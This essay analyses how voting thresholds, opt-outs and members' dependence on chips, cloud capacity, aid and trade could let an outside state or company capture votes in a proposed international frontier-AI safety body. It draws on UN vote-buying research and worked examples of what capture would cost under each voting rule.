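# Voting and membership rules that protect an international AI safety body from capture

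## What an international AI safety body would decide, and how a member can be captured

An international AI safety body would be an organisation of states that sets rules for frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and perhaps checks that companies and governments follow them. Nuclear energy and chemical weapons have long had such bodies. Frontier AI has none with binding powers, though many governments, scientists and AI companies called for common rules for much of 2026. If states build such a body, they will have to decide how it votes, who may join, who may opt out of a decision and what its staff can do without a vote. Those rules largely determine how many governments an outsider would have to persuade or pressure to steer the body.

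Suppose the body has 20 members, and an order to inspect a data centre needs 14 votes. Electricity records suggest that a company has begun a much larger training run than it declared. Fourteen governments read the technical file and intend to vote for an inspection. The evening before the vote, an official from the company's home country calls one of the fourteen. That government has paid for chips for its new national computing centre but has not received them, and the official mentions that the export licence depends on its vote. The government still thinks the inspection should happen, but it abstains, and the order fails with 13 votes.

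### What counts as capture

A member state is captured when it votes as a patron wishes, against its own judgement of the question, because of what the patron can give or withhold, such as trade, aid, investment, chips or access to AI models. The patron can be a state or a company, and it may hold a seat in the body itself, in which case it controls more votes than its own. The patron doesn't have to state a threat, because a government that knows where its chips come from can work out which vote the supplier expects.

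In the definition, "against its own judgement" refers to a government's judgement on the question before the body, such as whether the evidence justifies an inspection, rather than its judgement of the national interest as a whole. A government that gives up one inspection to keep its computing centre has judged, perhaps sensibly, that the chips matter more to its citizens, but it can still be captured in this sense. Capture does not require a weak or corrupt government, because a careful one may well give way when it weighs a large loss of its own against a small share of a common risk. Governments also rarely hold a single opinion, since the science ministry may want the inspection and the trade ministry may not. The practical test is how the government would have voted if the supplier had nothing to withhold.

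A government that honestly disagrees passes that test. If the fourteenth government had abstained because it found the electricity records unconvincing, its abstention would still have pleased the same official and spared the same company, but it would have abstained without the call.

Bargaining is harder to distinguish from capture, because a member that trades votes also supports things it would otherwise oppose. If the fourteenth government had held out for a later start date, or for one of its own experts on the inspection team, it would have been seeking a change to that decision or to another decision of the same body. The other members could have seen the demand and made a counter-offer. A chip licence comes from outside the body, usually in private, and only the supplier can offer it. Some cases share features of both. For example, a promise of aid to every state that adopts a testing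 standard is public, but the aid comes from outside the body.

"Capture" also has an older meaning, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Amodei (2026) uses this meaning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that critics have accused his company, the AI developer Anthropic, of "regulatory capture" for advocating regulation. That kind of capture influences the agency and the content of its rules, while capture of a member influences a government's vote and can happen even if the body's own staff are entirely honest. One company could attempt both by lobbying the staff over a test standard and hinting to a small state that its access to the company's models is under review.

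The best evidence of capture would be a record of the offer or threat, but a patron has every reason not to leave one. Without such a record, a member's voting pattern can suggest capture. One sign is a government that argues for an inspection and abstains three days later, with no new technical finding in between. Another is two governments that vote differently despite having similar experts and similar exposure to the risk, and that differ mainly in who supplies them. It would also suggest capture if a member voted one way in open ballots and another in secret ones, or changed its position soon after finding a second supplier.

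Each of these signs can appear without capture. Friendly states trade with each other and also tend to hold similar views, so a member voting with its suppliers proves little by itself. It is just as easy to miss real capture, because a thoroughly captured member may never state the view it is voting against, which leaves no change of position to notice. Statistical studies of aid, trade and voting can reveal more than any single case.

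### What the body would vote on

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal by leaders that the President of the Republic of Finland published, advocates an institution that can "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Those functions imply several decisions. Members would have to adopt the tests that a model must take before release. Somebody would have to declare that a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as the ability to give real help to a person building a biological weapon. Verification that goes beyond paperwork would also require somebody to order inspections.

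Some proposals go further and would have states restrict or permit training itself. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, want an international organisation that makes coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, and verify the caps by tracking AI chips. A body with that job would probably face disputes over particular runs, with billions of dollars at stake.

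The body would also vote on its budget, the head of its secretariat (the permanent staff, who ought to serve the body and not any member) and the admission of new members. These votes attract less attention, so a patient patron might prefer to target them. A patron that cannot stop this year's inspection can still try to cut the inspectors' budget, install a head who seldom proposes inspections, or bring in a few dependent states that will vote with it next year.

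In any of these votes, an outsider may want to block a decision that the other members want or force one that they don't. The patron in the inspection case was blocking, and it needed only one government because six others were already unwilling. If it had wanted to send inspectors into a rival's laboratory on thin evidence, it would have been forcing a decision and would have needed 14 votes.

Whether an outside patron needs to block a decision or force one through depends on the default, meaning what applies if the body reaches no decision. Suppose the patron wants a large training run to finish. If companies may train unless the body forbids it, the patron only has to block a prohibition. If they need the body's permission first, the patron must get a permit approved, and a rival who wants to stop the run has the easier task of blocking it. The voting threshold can be the same in both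 cases, so much of what follows about thresholds means little unless the reader knows the default.

### The voting rules

The examples below all use the same body of 20 members voting on an inspection.

| Rule | What a decision needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member's vote, or at least no vote against | 19 vote for and one against. It fails. |
| Consensus | No formal objection from any member present; the members do not vote | Three members dislike the inspection but stay silent. It passes. |
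| Simple majority | More votes for than against | Eight vote for, seven against, and five abstain. It passes. |
| Qualified majority | A threshold above half, such as two thirds of members, sometimes with a second condition such as a share of population | 13 vote for. It fails, because two thirds of 20 means 14. |
| Double majority | A majority in each of two separately counted groups or measures | Five members host frontier developers and 15 do not. All 15 vote for, but only two of the five do. It fails with 17 votes in favour. |
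| Weighted voting | A set share of votes, where members hold different numbers of them according to contributions, size, use or negotiation | Two large funders hold 15 votes each and the other 18 members hold one each. The two funders outvote everybody else, 30 to 18. |

A blocking minority is the smallest group of members whose refusal stops a decision. It is one member under unanimity and seven where a decision needs 14 of 20. An opt-out is a right to stay outside a decision that binds the other members. A state might, for example, accept the body's test standards but opt out of inspections on its own soil. A patron that wants to keep a data centre in that state from being inspected then needs to influence only that state, however the other members vote.

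### Where the institutions stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international body can order an inspection of a frontier developer or halt a training run. The European Union comes closest, since its AI Act binds companies that put models on the EU market, but it is a regional union legislating for its own territory. International efforts beyond the EU are limited to appeals, pledges, panels and proposals, including the World AI Cooperation Organization that China put forward in 2025.

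Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, initiated the Call for Control, which was published on 21 September 2026. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed it at launch. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They are more cautious about the new institution, asking UN member states to "explore creating" it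 and leaving its membership and voting rules open.

The United States responded within two days. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects" international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same article describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the United States seems to object more to a standing authority than to any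 agreement.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the next text, on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The French presidency uses a different title for the text, in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed this text but were not on the September list. The United States, China and Google did not sign.

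The Paris signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and the developers promise to build ways of shutting their own models down. Oversight stays with "competent national authorities". The signatories also recognise that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can help make test methods and results comparable between countries, but this technical role gives the network no say over whether a model may run. They agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. The text gives nobody a vote, so a patron has little reason to try to capture a signatory.

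The UN's AI institutions are advisory. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces two of them to a report by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of governments, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the Panel released its preliminary report there.

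States are divided even over the UN's role in hosting such talks. On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft that would affirm that role for non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU objected, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Such a resolution would not be binding, but the vote shows how much the result can depend on the voting rule. The draft needed only more votes for than against. It would have needed 91 votes under a rule requiring two thirds of the votes for and against, and 97 under one requiring a majority of all 193 UN members. Under consensus a single objector could have stopped it. On the same day the committee passed a text on sand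 and dust storms by 179 votes to three, and under unanimity those three states would have defeated it.

Zambia abstained on the AI draft, citing a lack of secured funds for poorer countries to take part in the second Global Dialogue. This looks like ordinary bargaining, because the reason concerns the matter under discussion and nothing in the report of the meeting suggests that a patron influenced the vote. Analysts can also compare Zambia's public explanation with its earlier and later positions.

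The AI companies have asked for more than most governments have. After Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation in June, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* says both companies want a watchdog, which slightly overstates the evidence on Anthropic. Anthropic said in June that an option to "slow or temporarily pause" would be wise, as quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. It added that a real pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify each other, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. At the Security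 Council in September, Amodei asked for functions of an international body but not for the body itself. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he called for verification systems that states could use, common testing standards and a system for notifying serious incidents.

Two of the industry's proposals would also make chips or models a reward for membership. In July Altman suggested a US-led forum that "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A month earlier Amodei had proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries, with each nation keeping full authority over its own affairs.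 Offering an inducement is reasonable, because states may not join or comply without one. But a supplier that can use an export licence to reward a member for following the rules can also use it to reward a vote. Much would depend on who decides whether a member has followed the rules. If the supplier decides alone, every member that needs its chips will depend on the supplier's favour from the day it joins.

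## How economic dependence changes votes

Almost every country depends on others for something it can't easily make, and most still vote as they like at international meetings. A supplier gains leverage when ending the trade would hurt its customer much more than itself. The economist Albert Hirschman described this in 1945 in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. His "influence effect" is the power a dominant state gains by arranging its trade to create this imbalance (summarised in Eichengreen, 2026). Hirschman thought ordinary trade between a large country and a small one already contained some of this power, whether or not anybody had planned it.

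A small country might sell 40% of its exports to a large neighbour, which gets only 0.5% of its imports from the small country. If the trade stopped, the small country would probably have a recession, while the neighbour would have to find a few new suppliers. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) measures leverage by how unequally two countries depend on each other's goods, and gives more weight to goods that are hard to replace. Wheat importers can usually find another seller, but buyers of the most advanced AI chips often can't.

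### From dependence to a vote

Economic dependence starts to affect a member's vote when its patron links the two, or when the member expects it to. The patron can promise a reward or threaten a punishment. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US diplomats were "hinting at greater trade" in return for Chile's support, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *The Geoeconomics of Imports* (Chen and Wu, 2026). Yemen lost US aid after it refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq before the first Gulf War, according to *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006). Such deals between states are legal and fairly routine, according to *International Vote Buying* (2013), although most countries would prosecute the same conduct in their own elections as bribery.

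A patron that promises a member money for its vote has to pay if the promise works, but it has to act on a threat only if the threat fails. If the member defies the threat, the patron must either carry it out and lose a customer or back down and look weak. The member knows this and will consider how likely the patron is to follow through.

Let L be what the government would lose if the patron carried out the threat, and p the chance that it would. Against that, the government sets V, the value it puts on the right decision, multiplied by q, the chance that its own vote settles the matter. It may also gain something from voting as it believes whatever the result, such as approval at home. Call that S. The government gives in when

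p × L > q × V + S

Suppose the government that was waiting for chips when the inspection order came up values them at $200 million and sees a 30% chance of losing them if it defies the pressure. Defiance then has an expected cost of $60 million. The government values the inspection at $40 million and its reputation at $5 million. Even if it is certain that its vote will decide the matter, it gives in, because the $60 million expected cost exceeds the $45 million it would gain.

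The calculation changes if the government believes that 16 members support the inspection and only 14 votes are needed. Its own vote then seems very unlikely to affect the outcome, so any threat with an expected cost above $5 million is enough to change the government's vote. A patron could exploit this by privately threatening three of the 16. Each would assume that the other 15 were holding firm and give in to a small threat, and the order would fail with 13 votes.

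The patron also needs to know how the member voted, and a recorded vote lets it check. Since the mid-1980s, US law has required the State Department to report how countries vote at the UN on questions important to the United States, and has made that record a criterion for giving aid. Carter and Stone (2014) write in *Democracy and Multilateralism* that "buying votes is official policy." They count an abstention as agreement with the United States because American diplomats often work hard to get one. A member under pressure may find an abstention easier to explain at home than an open change of side. Where a decision needs a fixed number of yes votes, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

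### Why a small state's vote is cheap

In a body with equal votes, a country of 700,000 people has the same vote as one of 70 million, but a much smaller sum makes a difference to the smaller country's budget. In 2008 Iran paid the Solomon Islands $200,000 in exchange for future votes against Israel in the UN General Assembly. *Does US aid buy UN general assembly votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) suggests that small countries receive a surprisingly large amount of aid for their population partly because their votes cost less to buy.

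Small states also care less about many of the questions they vote on. A foreign ministry with a dozen diplomats can't form a considered view on everything from fisheries to outer space, so it concentrates on the few subjects that affect it most. *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?* links this lack of capacity to inconsistent voting. Poor and often small states change their votes more, partly because they work out positions on subjects where they had earlier abstained or stayed away. States that depend more on aid also vote less consistently. Some of these changes therefore happen because a government has learned about a subject, not because another state has bought its vote.

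Frontier AI may differ because V could be high even for a country with no AI industry, which could still suffer badly from a pathogen designed with a model's help. But a high V doesn't protect a government's vote if it thinks other members will order the inspection anyway. A government without its own AI experts also may not know how high V should be, while anybody can see what a patron's offer of a computing centre is worth.

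### Aid, trade and votes at the United Nations

Studies of vote buying have to separate bought votes from those of countries that simply agree with the patron. Trade makes this harder because it can change a government's own preferences. *International Friends and Enemies* (Kleinman, Liu and Redding, 2024) used China's entry into the world economy and the falling cost of air travel as outside shocks to economic ties, and found that closer economic ties caused closer political ones. This effect may be partly capture and partly governments coming to agree with their trading partners, and the two look identical in voting records.

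Kuziemko and Werker avoided much of this problem by using the rotation of seats on the UN Security Council. Ten of the Council's 15 seats rotate among countries, which serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately. A country's friendships stay much the same over those years, but the value of its vote rises sharply when it joins the Council and falls sharply when it leaves. Using US aid figures for 1946 to 2001, they compared the aid each developing country received while on the Council with the aid it received in other years.

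Kuziemko and Werker found that US aid rose by 59% when a country joined the council. The rise was nearly 170% in the years when the council was most in the news, and there was essentially none in the quietest years. The timing is also consistent with vote buying. Aid was normal in the year before the country's election to the council, rose in the election year, and fell back once the term ended. If a seat simply made a country's needs better known, the extra aid would probably last longer and depend less on the news. UN aid rose by 8% on average, which is too small a rise to distinguish from chance, but by 53% in the years of heaviest coverage. The UN effect seems to come from UNICEF, over which the United States has long had great control.

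Studies that measure payments to UN Security Council members don't show whether votes followed. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* examines this using council votes from 1960 to 2015. It argues that the United States pays with its own aid when the American public likes the recipient, and through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund when the public is more sceptical. *U.S. Power Politics and the United Nations*, a case study of Yugoslavia's break-up, loosely fits that pattern. It found no evidence of vote buying with bilateral aid and some signs of it with multilateral aid.

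Trade rises in a similar way when a country joins the council. Chen and Wu followed about 900 US-listed companies and compared new members with countries that had declared a candidacy but never won a seat. The companies' imports from a new member rose by about 16%, or roughly $100 million a year for each country. Chen and Wu found no such rise in the imports of the other four permanent members. The American increase was concentrated in goods that the new members were relatively bad at producing, which is hard to explain commercially. It was also concentrated in countries that were neither close to the United States nor firmly opposed to it. A patron has little reason to reward a country that would vote with it anyway. Countries with larger increases also voted more closely with the United States, though Chen and Wu can't rule out that the trade was a reward for votes already cast.

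The companies apparently acted without orders. New members' goods faced lower duties, and their contractors won more federal business. The increase was also larger among companies whose main lobbying issues came before senators who sat on the Foreign Relations Committee. A patron state can therefore steer the commercial ties of companies it doesn't own, which matters for AI because private companies sell most of the chips and models.

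The evidence is more contested for the General Assembly, whose resolutions aren't binding. Dreher and his colleagues studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and separated US aid by type. They expected aid with few restrictions to influence votes more, and it did. General budget support, which a government can spend largely as it likes, accounted for most of the effect of aid that wasn't tied to projects. Grants that recipients could spend outside the United States were also associated with voting more like the United States. Project aid had no clear effect once the study accounted for the possibility that votes influence aid.

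To make that allowance, they used aid from the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which have little reputation for rewarding UN votes. Where those four give more, the United States often does too, presumably because the need is greater. The part of US aid that rises and falls with theirs should therefore depend little on how the recipient voted, although their aid predicts US aid rather weakly. If aid given in response to need still changes votes, governments may be adjusting to their dependence without anyone having offered them a deal.

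The effect is small. Dreher and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in US aid not tied to projects raised a country's agreement with the United States by 0.03%. If that held for larger changes, doubling the aid would take a country from agreeing on 30 votes in 100 to about 31. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors, and they list several earlier studies that found no effect of aid on votes.

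Carter and Stone tried to separate countries' preferences from American pressure. They studied 14,337 decisions by 136 countries, all on votes that the State Department had called important. In their model, each country votes while anticipating the response of the United States, which then cuts, raises or maintains that country's aid. They counted a punishment or reward only when aid was well outside the range predicted by past payments and current commitments. By that strict test, 4.6% of votes against the United States brought a punishment and 7% of votes with it brought a reward.

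Democracies sided with the United States on 41% of these votes and other countries on 29%. Carter and Stone attributed the gap mainly to aid pressure rather than shared values. Poor democracies disliked US positions more than autocracies did, but they had more reason to believe American threats and promises. The United States was reluctant to cut aid to autocrats whose bases or stability it needed. Nicaragua shows how the pressure could work on a new democracy. It supported the United States on a Middle East resolution in 1991 and received extra aid, then opposed it on all but one important vote the next year and had its aid cut sharply. The aid also responded to cooperation in other areas, so the votes may not have been the only reason for these changes.

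This analysis assumes that nothing unobserved influences both the country's vote and the American response, which is unlikely when the same governments deal with each other every year. In a preliminary paper, *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2020) reran the analysis with that assumption relaxed and found that democracies were not necessarily more susceptible to punishment. Their finding casts more doubt on the claim about which governments give way than on the general link between aid and votes.

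They also describe a 2018 study by Woo and Chung, which found that after the Cold War US aid tended to rise for countries that had moved away from the United States. This complicates all these studies. Aid and friendly votes will rise together if a patron rewards loyal voters, but the most aid may go to countries with unfriendly records if it courts doubtful ones. If it does both, there could be almost no correlation between aid and votes, so a null result is weaker evidence against vote buying than it seems.

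Another reason for caution in applying the General Assembly results to an AI body is that the important resolutions in Carter and Stone's data all passed comfortably, and they think the United States was paying to look less isolated. A patron trying to stop an inspection of its own laboratory would have far more at stake and would presumably pay more. The other members would also have better reasons to resist. The Security Council, whose decisions are binding, is probably the closer comparison.

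### Chinese trade, lending and aid

Findings on China vary a good deal with the kind of economic tie. Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached?*, found that China's commercially oriented aid moved recipients' foreign policy towards China's, but only under certain conditions. *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment* compares African countries' UN votes with Chinese lending to them from 2000 to 2020, and reports that lending reduced support for China while trade and direct investment increased it.

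The study suggests that countries vote with China more when they trade with it and less when they borrow from it, but the result on borrowing is shaky. Separating cause from effect requires something that changes a country's borrowing and has no other connection with its votes. The study uses the ratio of Chinese debt to national income, which is itself a measure of borrowing and may well reflect how friendly the two governments already are.

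Emergency credit has a clearer effect, at least for a while. *China's bilateral swap agreements and foreign policy* finds that countries moved closer to China soon after signing agreements for credit they could draw on in a crisis. The shift came mainly from financially vulnerable countries and those that already supported China's global leadership. The first group fits Hirschman's account well, since a government with nowhere else to borrow has the most to lose. The second group may just have been strengthening existing ties with China.

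The best-designed study in this group again relies on a rotation, this time of the chairs of the African Union and of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Chen (2025), in *Strategies of a Rising Power*, found that governments in the chair received seven times more commitments from Chinese government agencies than other governments did. The pattern appeared only where both the lender and the recipient had links to their governments, so ordinary commercial lending doesn't explain it. Like the work on Security Council aid, the study doesn't show what China got in return.

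*Balancing Between Powers*, an April 2026 conference paper on trade with China and the United States, reports that trade ties affect countries' general diplomacy at the UN, but that this effect weakens under strategic and security pressures. If governments come to see frontier AI mainly as a security problem, trade may sway fewer votes on it than on other subjects. But some of the goods a patron could withhold, especially chips, would also be security goods.

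### Chips, cloud capacity and AI models

Some of the ways countries depend on AI suppliers are easier to use as pressure than others. Export licences for advanced chips give the most direct leverage. The government that controls a licence can refuse or delay it, and officials seldom have to explain a delay. Chips already installed keep working, so the threat mainly concerns the next shipment, and it grows as the member's old chips become outdated.

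Cloud capacity is computing power that a customer rents in a provider's data centre, and the provider can suspend it much faster than a chip becomes obsolete. A ministry that runs its tax system on one company's cloud could be in difficulty within hours. A company can suspend access to a frontier model in much the same way, but it can also reduce access quietly. It might release its newest model in a country three months late and cite safety checks or a shortage of capacity, and the government would struggle to prove another motive. A member that has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, can keep using it even if the developer objects to its vote.

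Leverage in data-centre investment shifts over time. Before construction, the company can go elsewhere, and a host government that has promised thousands of jobs will be anxious to please it. Once the centre is built, the company can't move it, and the host can tax or regulate it. But the centre will need new chips every few years, so the licence for them becomes a source of leverage again.

These ties are more dangerous when they all lead to one company. A government that gets its chips, cloud and models from three suppliers can manage without one of them. If one company supplies all three and its training run is being inspected, the government depends on a supplier with a direct interest in its vote. The government may also depend on the company's home state, which may want it to vote the same way.

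The United States used chip access as a political reward on a large scale in July 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had loosened its controls on the United Arab Emirates, so that the UAE government and approved companies no longer needed licences for advanced computing equipment. The companies included G42 and Core42 from the UAE, and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. The official notice gave several reasons, including trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also said that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February.

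Besides AI, the change opened up technology for producing oil and gas, according to *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026). *美国“论功行赏”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting by the news site Guancha (观察者网), adds that the UAE had carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran. The UAE had been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration, and during the war its officials appealed directly to the White House. In 2025 the Trump administration had made a preliminary decision to allow some chip exports.

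This case did not involve a vote, and the UAE may not have been acting against its own judgement. According to Guancha, the UAE first advised the United States to avoid war and changed its position after Iranian drones attacked it, which would be enough to explain the change. The case is better evidence for an earlier step in how dependence changes votes. It shows that a government will grant chip access in return for political support and state the reason in an official notice that other customers can read.

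Influence ran in both directions. Guancha reports that a fund under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, had paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats in Congress suggested that the chip decision looked like payment for privileges. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and the official in charge of export controls said that the discussions hadn't involved the family or the company's executives. Whether or not the investment affected the decision, a rich customer can influence its supplier in ways that the Solomon Islands can't.

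The terms of access affect how long the leverage lasts. Guancha describes G42's freedom to buy chips as lasting at least nine months. If a patron has to renew a permission regularly, it can review the member's votes each time. A permanent exemption gives the member more security, although the patron can still threaten to repeal it.

None of the UN studies above measures access to chips, cloud capacity or models, and their results suggest different estimates of how much such access would affect votes. A chip licence is like project aid, which had little clear effect, in that the government can't spend it on anything else. But there may be no other source of chips, which makes a licence also resemble emergency credit, and that had more effect. A better estimate would probably need a design like the Security Council one. If an AI body had a board with rotating seats, researchers could compare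 each member's licence approvals and cloud contracts before, during and after its term, provided that suppliers and governments published them.

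## How many members an outsider needs under each rule

In a body where every member has one vote, the number of governments a patron must control depends on the number of members, n, and the number of votes a decision needs, m. The patron needs m members to force through a decision that nobody else wants, and n − m + 1 to block one that everybody else wants, since that leaves the supporters one vote short. In the 20-member body with a threshold of 14, forcing a decision through takes 14 members and blocking one takes seven.

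The number of members the patron needs to force a decision and the number it needs to block one always add up to n + 1, which is 21 here. Each vote added to the threshold means the patron needs one more member to force a decision and one fewer to block one, so no threshold gives the best protection against both. At a threshold of 11 votes, the patron needs 11 members to force a decision and 10 to block one. Under unanimity, it needs 20 to force and one to block. Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) treats the power to initiate action and the power to prevent it as separate quantities, a distinction that matters more once members have unequal votes.

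These counts assume that the patron has no honest allies, whereas in the inspection case it had six. They also treat an abstention as a refusal, but some bodies compare only the votes for and against. In those bodies, a patron could defeat a 12–8 majority by getting two of the 12 to vote no or four to abstain. Bouton explains in *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?* that an abstention counts as silent consent in most of the European Council's unanimous decisions. To block one of these, the patron would need a member to object openly.

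The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a related trade-off in 1962 in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of later votes she will be on. The more people who have to agree, the less likely they are to make a decision that harms her, and under unanimity she can always refuse. But agreement also takes more time and bargaining, and the amount rises steeply near unanimity because the group can no longer turn to somebody else when one voter demands too much. She should choose the rule that minimizes the total of the expected harm and the burden of reaching agreement. Buchanan and Tullock see no reason why that should usually be a simple majority, and they expect people to want higher thresholds for decisions that could take away their rights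 or property.

An outside patron makes unanimity worse than Buchanan and Tullock suggest. Their holdout wants a bigger share of the group's gains, which the other members can offer. A captured member is holding out for chips or aid from its patron, which the others don't control, so they may have nothing to offer it.

Buchanan and Tullock assume that people can't predict which side they will be on, and they concede that their analysis has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one starts with a clear advantage. This assumption also fits an AI body badly, because states that host frontier developers already know that most inspections would take place on their soil.

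Governments have often chosen unanimity despite its risks. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey, reports that after the Second World War about 45% of international organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to choose unanimity. If governments come to treat frontier AI as a security matter, they may well choose unanimity again, and an outsider could then block a decision by capturing one member.

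### Why a shared patron matters more than many dependent members

Suppose each of the 20 members has a 5% chance of being captured on any given vote, and that one member's capture makes no other's more likely. The 5% is only for illustration. Under unanimity a decision survives only if all 20 members hold out, so the chance that somebody blocks it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If 14 of the 20 votes are enough to pass a decision, blocking it takes seven captured members. The chance that at least seven are captured is about 0.003%, or roughly one vote in 30,000. If 17 votes are needed, four captured members can block, and the chance that at least four are captured is 1.6%.

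In these figures, the almost perfect safety of a 14-vote rule depends heavily on the assumption that members are captured independently. If seven members bought all their advanced chips from one country, and always gave way when it pressed them together on one vote in ten, the risk of blocking would be at least 10%, about 3,000 times higher. Other members could raise it further if they had patrons of their own or honest objections.

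Some of that increase comes from replacing a 5% chance with a 10% one. To remove this effect, suppose each of the 20 members has a 10% chance of being captured by its own patron, and the patrons act separately but want the same result. The chance that seven or more members are captured is only about 0.24%. Under this rule, a body with 20 members dependent on 20 different patrons is therefore much safer than one with seven members dependent on a single patron.

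Under unanimity, shared dependence has the opposite effect and makes blocking less frequent. If all 20 members depended on the same patron, and it pressed them on 5% of votes, it would block 5% of decisions, compared with 64% if each member were pressed independently at the same rate. A patron needs only one member to block a decision, so controlling more members adds nothing, while each additional patron is another possible source of a veto. The number of patrons is therefore the main concern under unanimity, while the size of the largest group that depends on one patron matters more under a qualified majority.

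This gives a rough test for a threshold. Let n be the number of members in the body and c the number in the largest such group. The threshold must be higher than c, so that the patron cannot force decisions with that group alone, and no higher than n − c, so that the patron cannot block decisions with it. If c is seven in a body of 20, any threshold from eight to 13 passes, and 14 fails by one vote. If c is ten or more, no threshold passes. The test is harder to pass when other members have honest objections. If six governments are unwilling to approve an inspection and seven others are captured, only seven are left to vote for it, which is short of any majority.

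### What the votes would cost

Some members would also cost more to capture than others, and a patron would presumably start with the cheapest. Suppose the cheapest member of the 20-member body would cost $5 million, the next $10 million, and so on up to $100 million.

| Votes needed | Members needed to block | Cost of blocking | Members needed to force | Cost of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | $275 million | 11 | $330 million |
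| 14 | 7 | $140 million | 14 | $525 million |
| 17 | 4 | $50 million | 17 | $765 million |
| 20 (unanimity) | 1 | $5 million | 20 | $1,050 million |

Under unanimity, blocking a decision costs only the price of the cheapest member, however independent the rest are. Protecting that member doesn't help much. If finding a new chip supplier raised that member's price from $5 million to $50 million, the patron would pay the second-cheapest member $10 million instead. With a threshold of 14, the cost of blocking is the combined price of the seven cheapest members. Making the other 13 more independent would raise the cost of forcing a decision through but leave the cost of blocking unchanged.

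The table assumes that the patron knows every member's price, pays each one separately and has no competitor. It also covers promises rather than threats. The patron pays nothing when a threat works, though threatening seven governments may still take more effort and credibility than threatening one.

### When a rival is also buying votes

If a rival wants the opposite result, an outsider may spend less by buying more votes than the rule requires. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that this is often true when the two buyers make their offers in turn and the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition.

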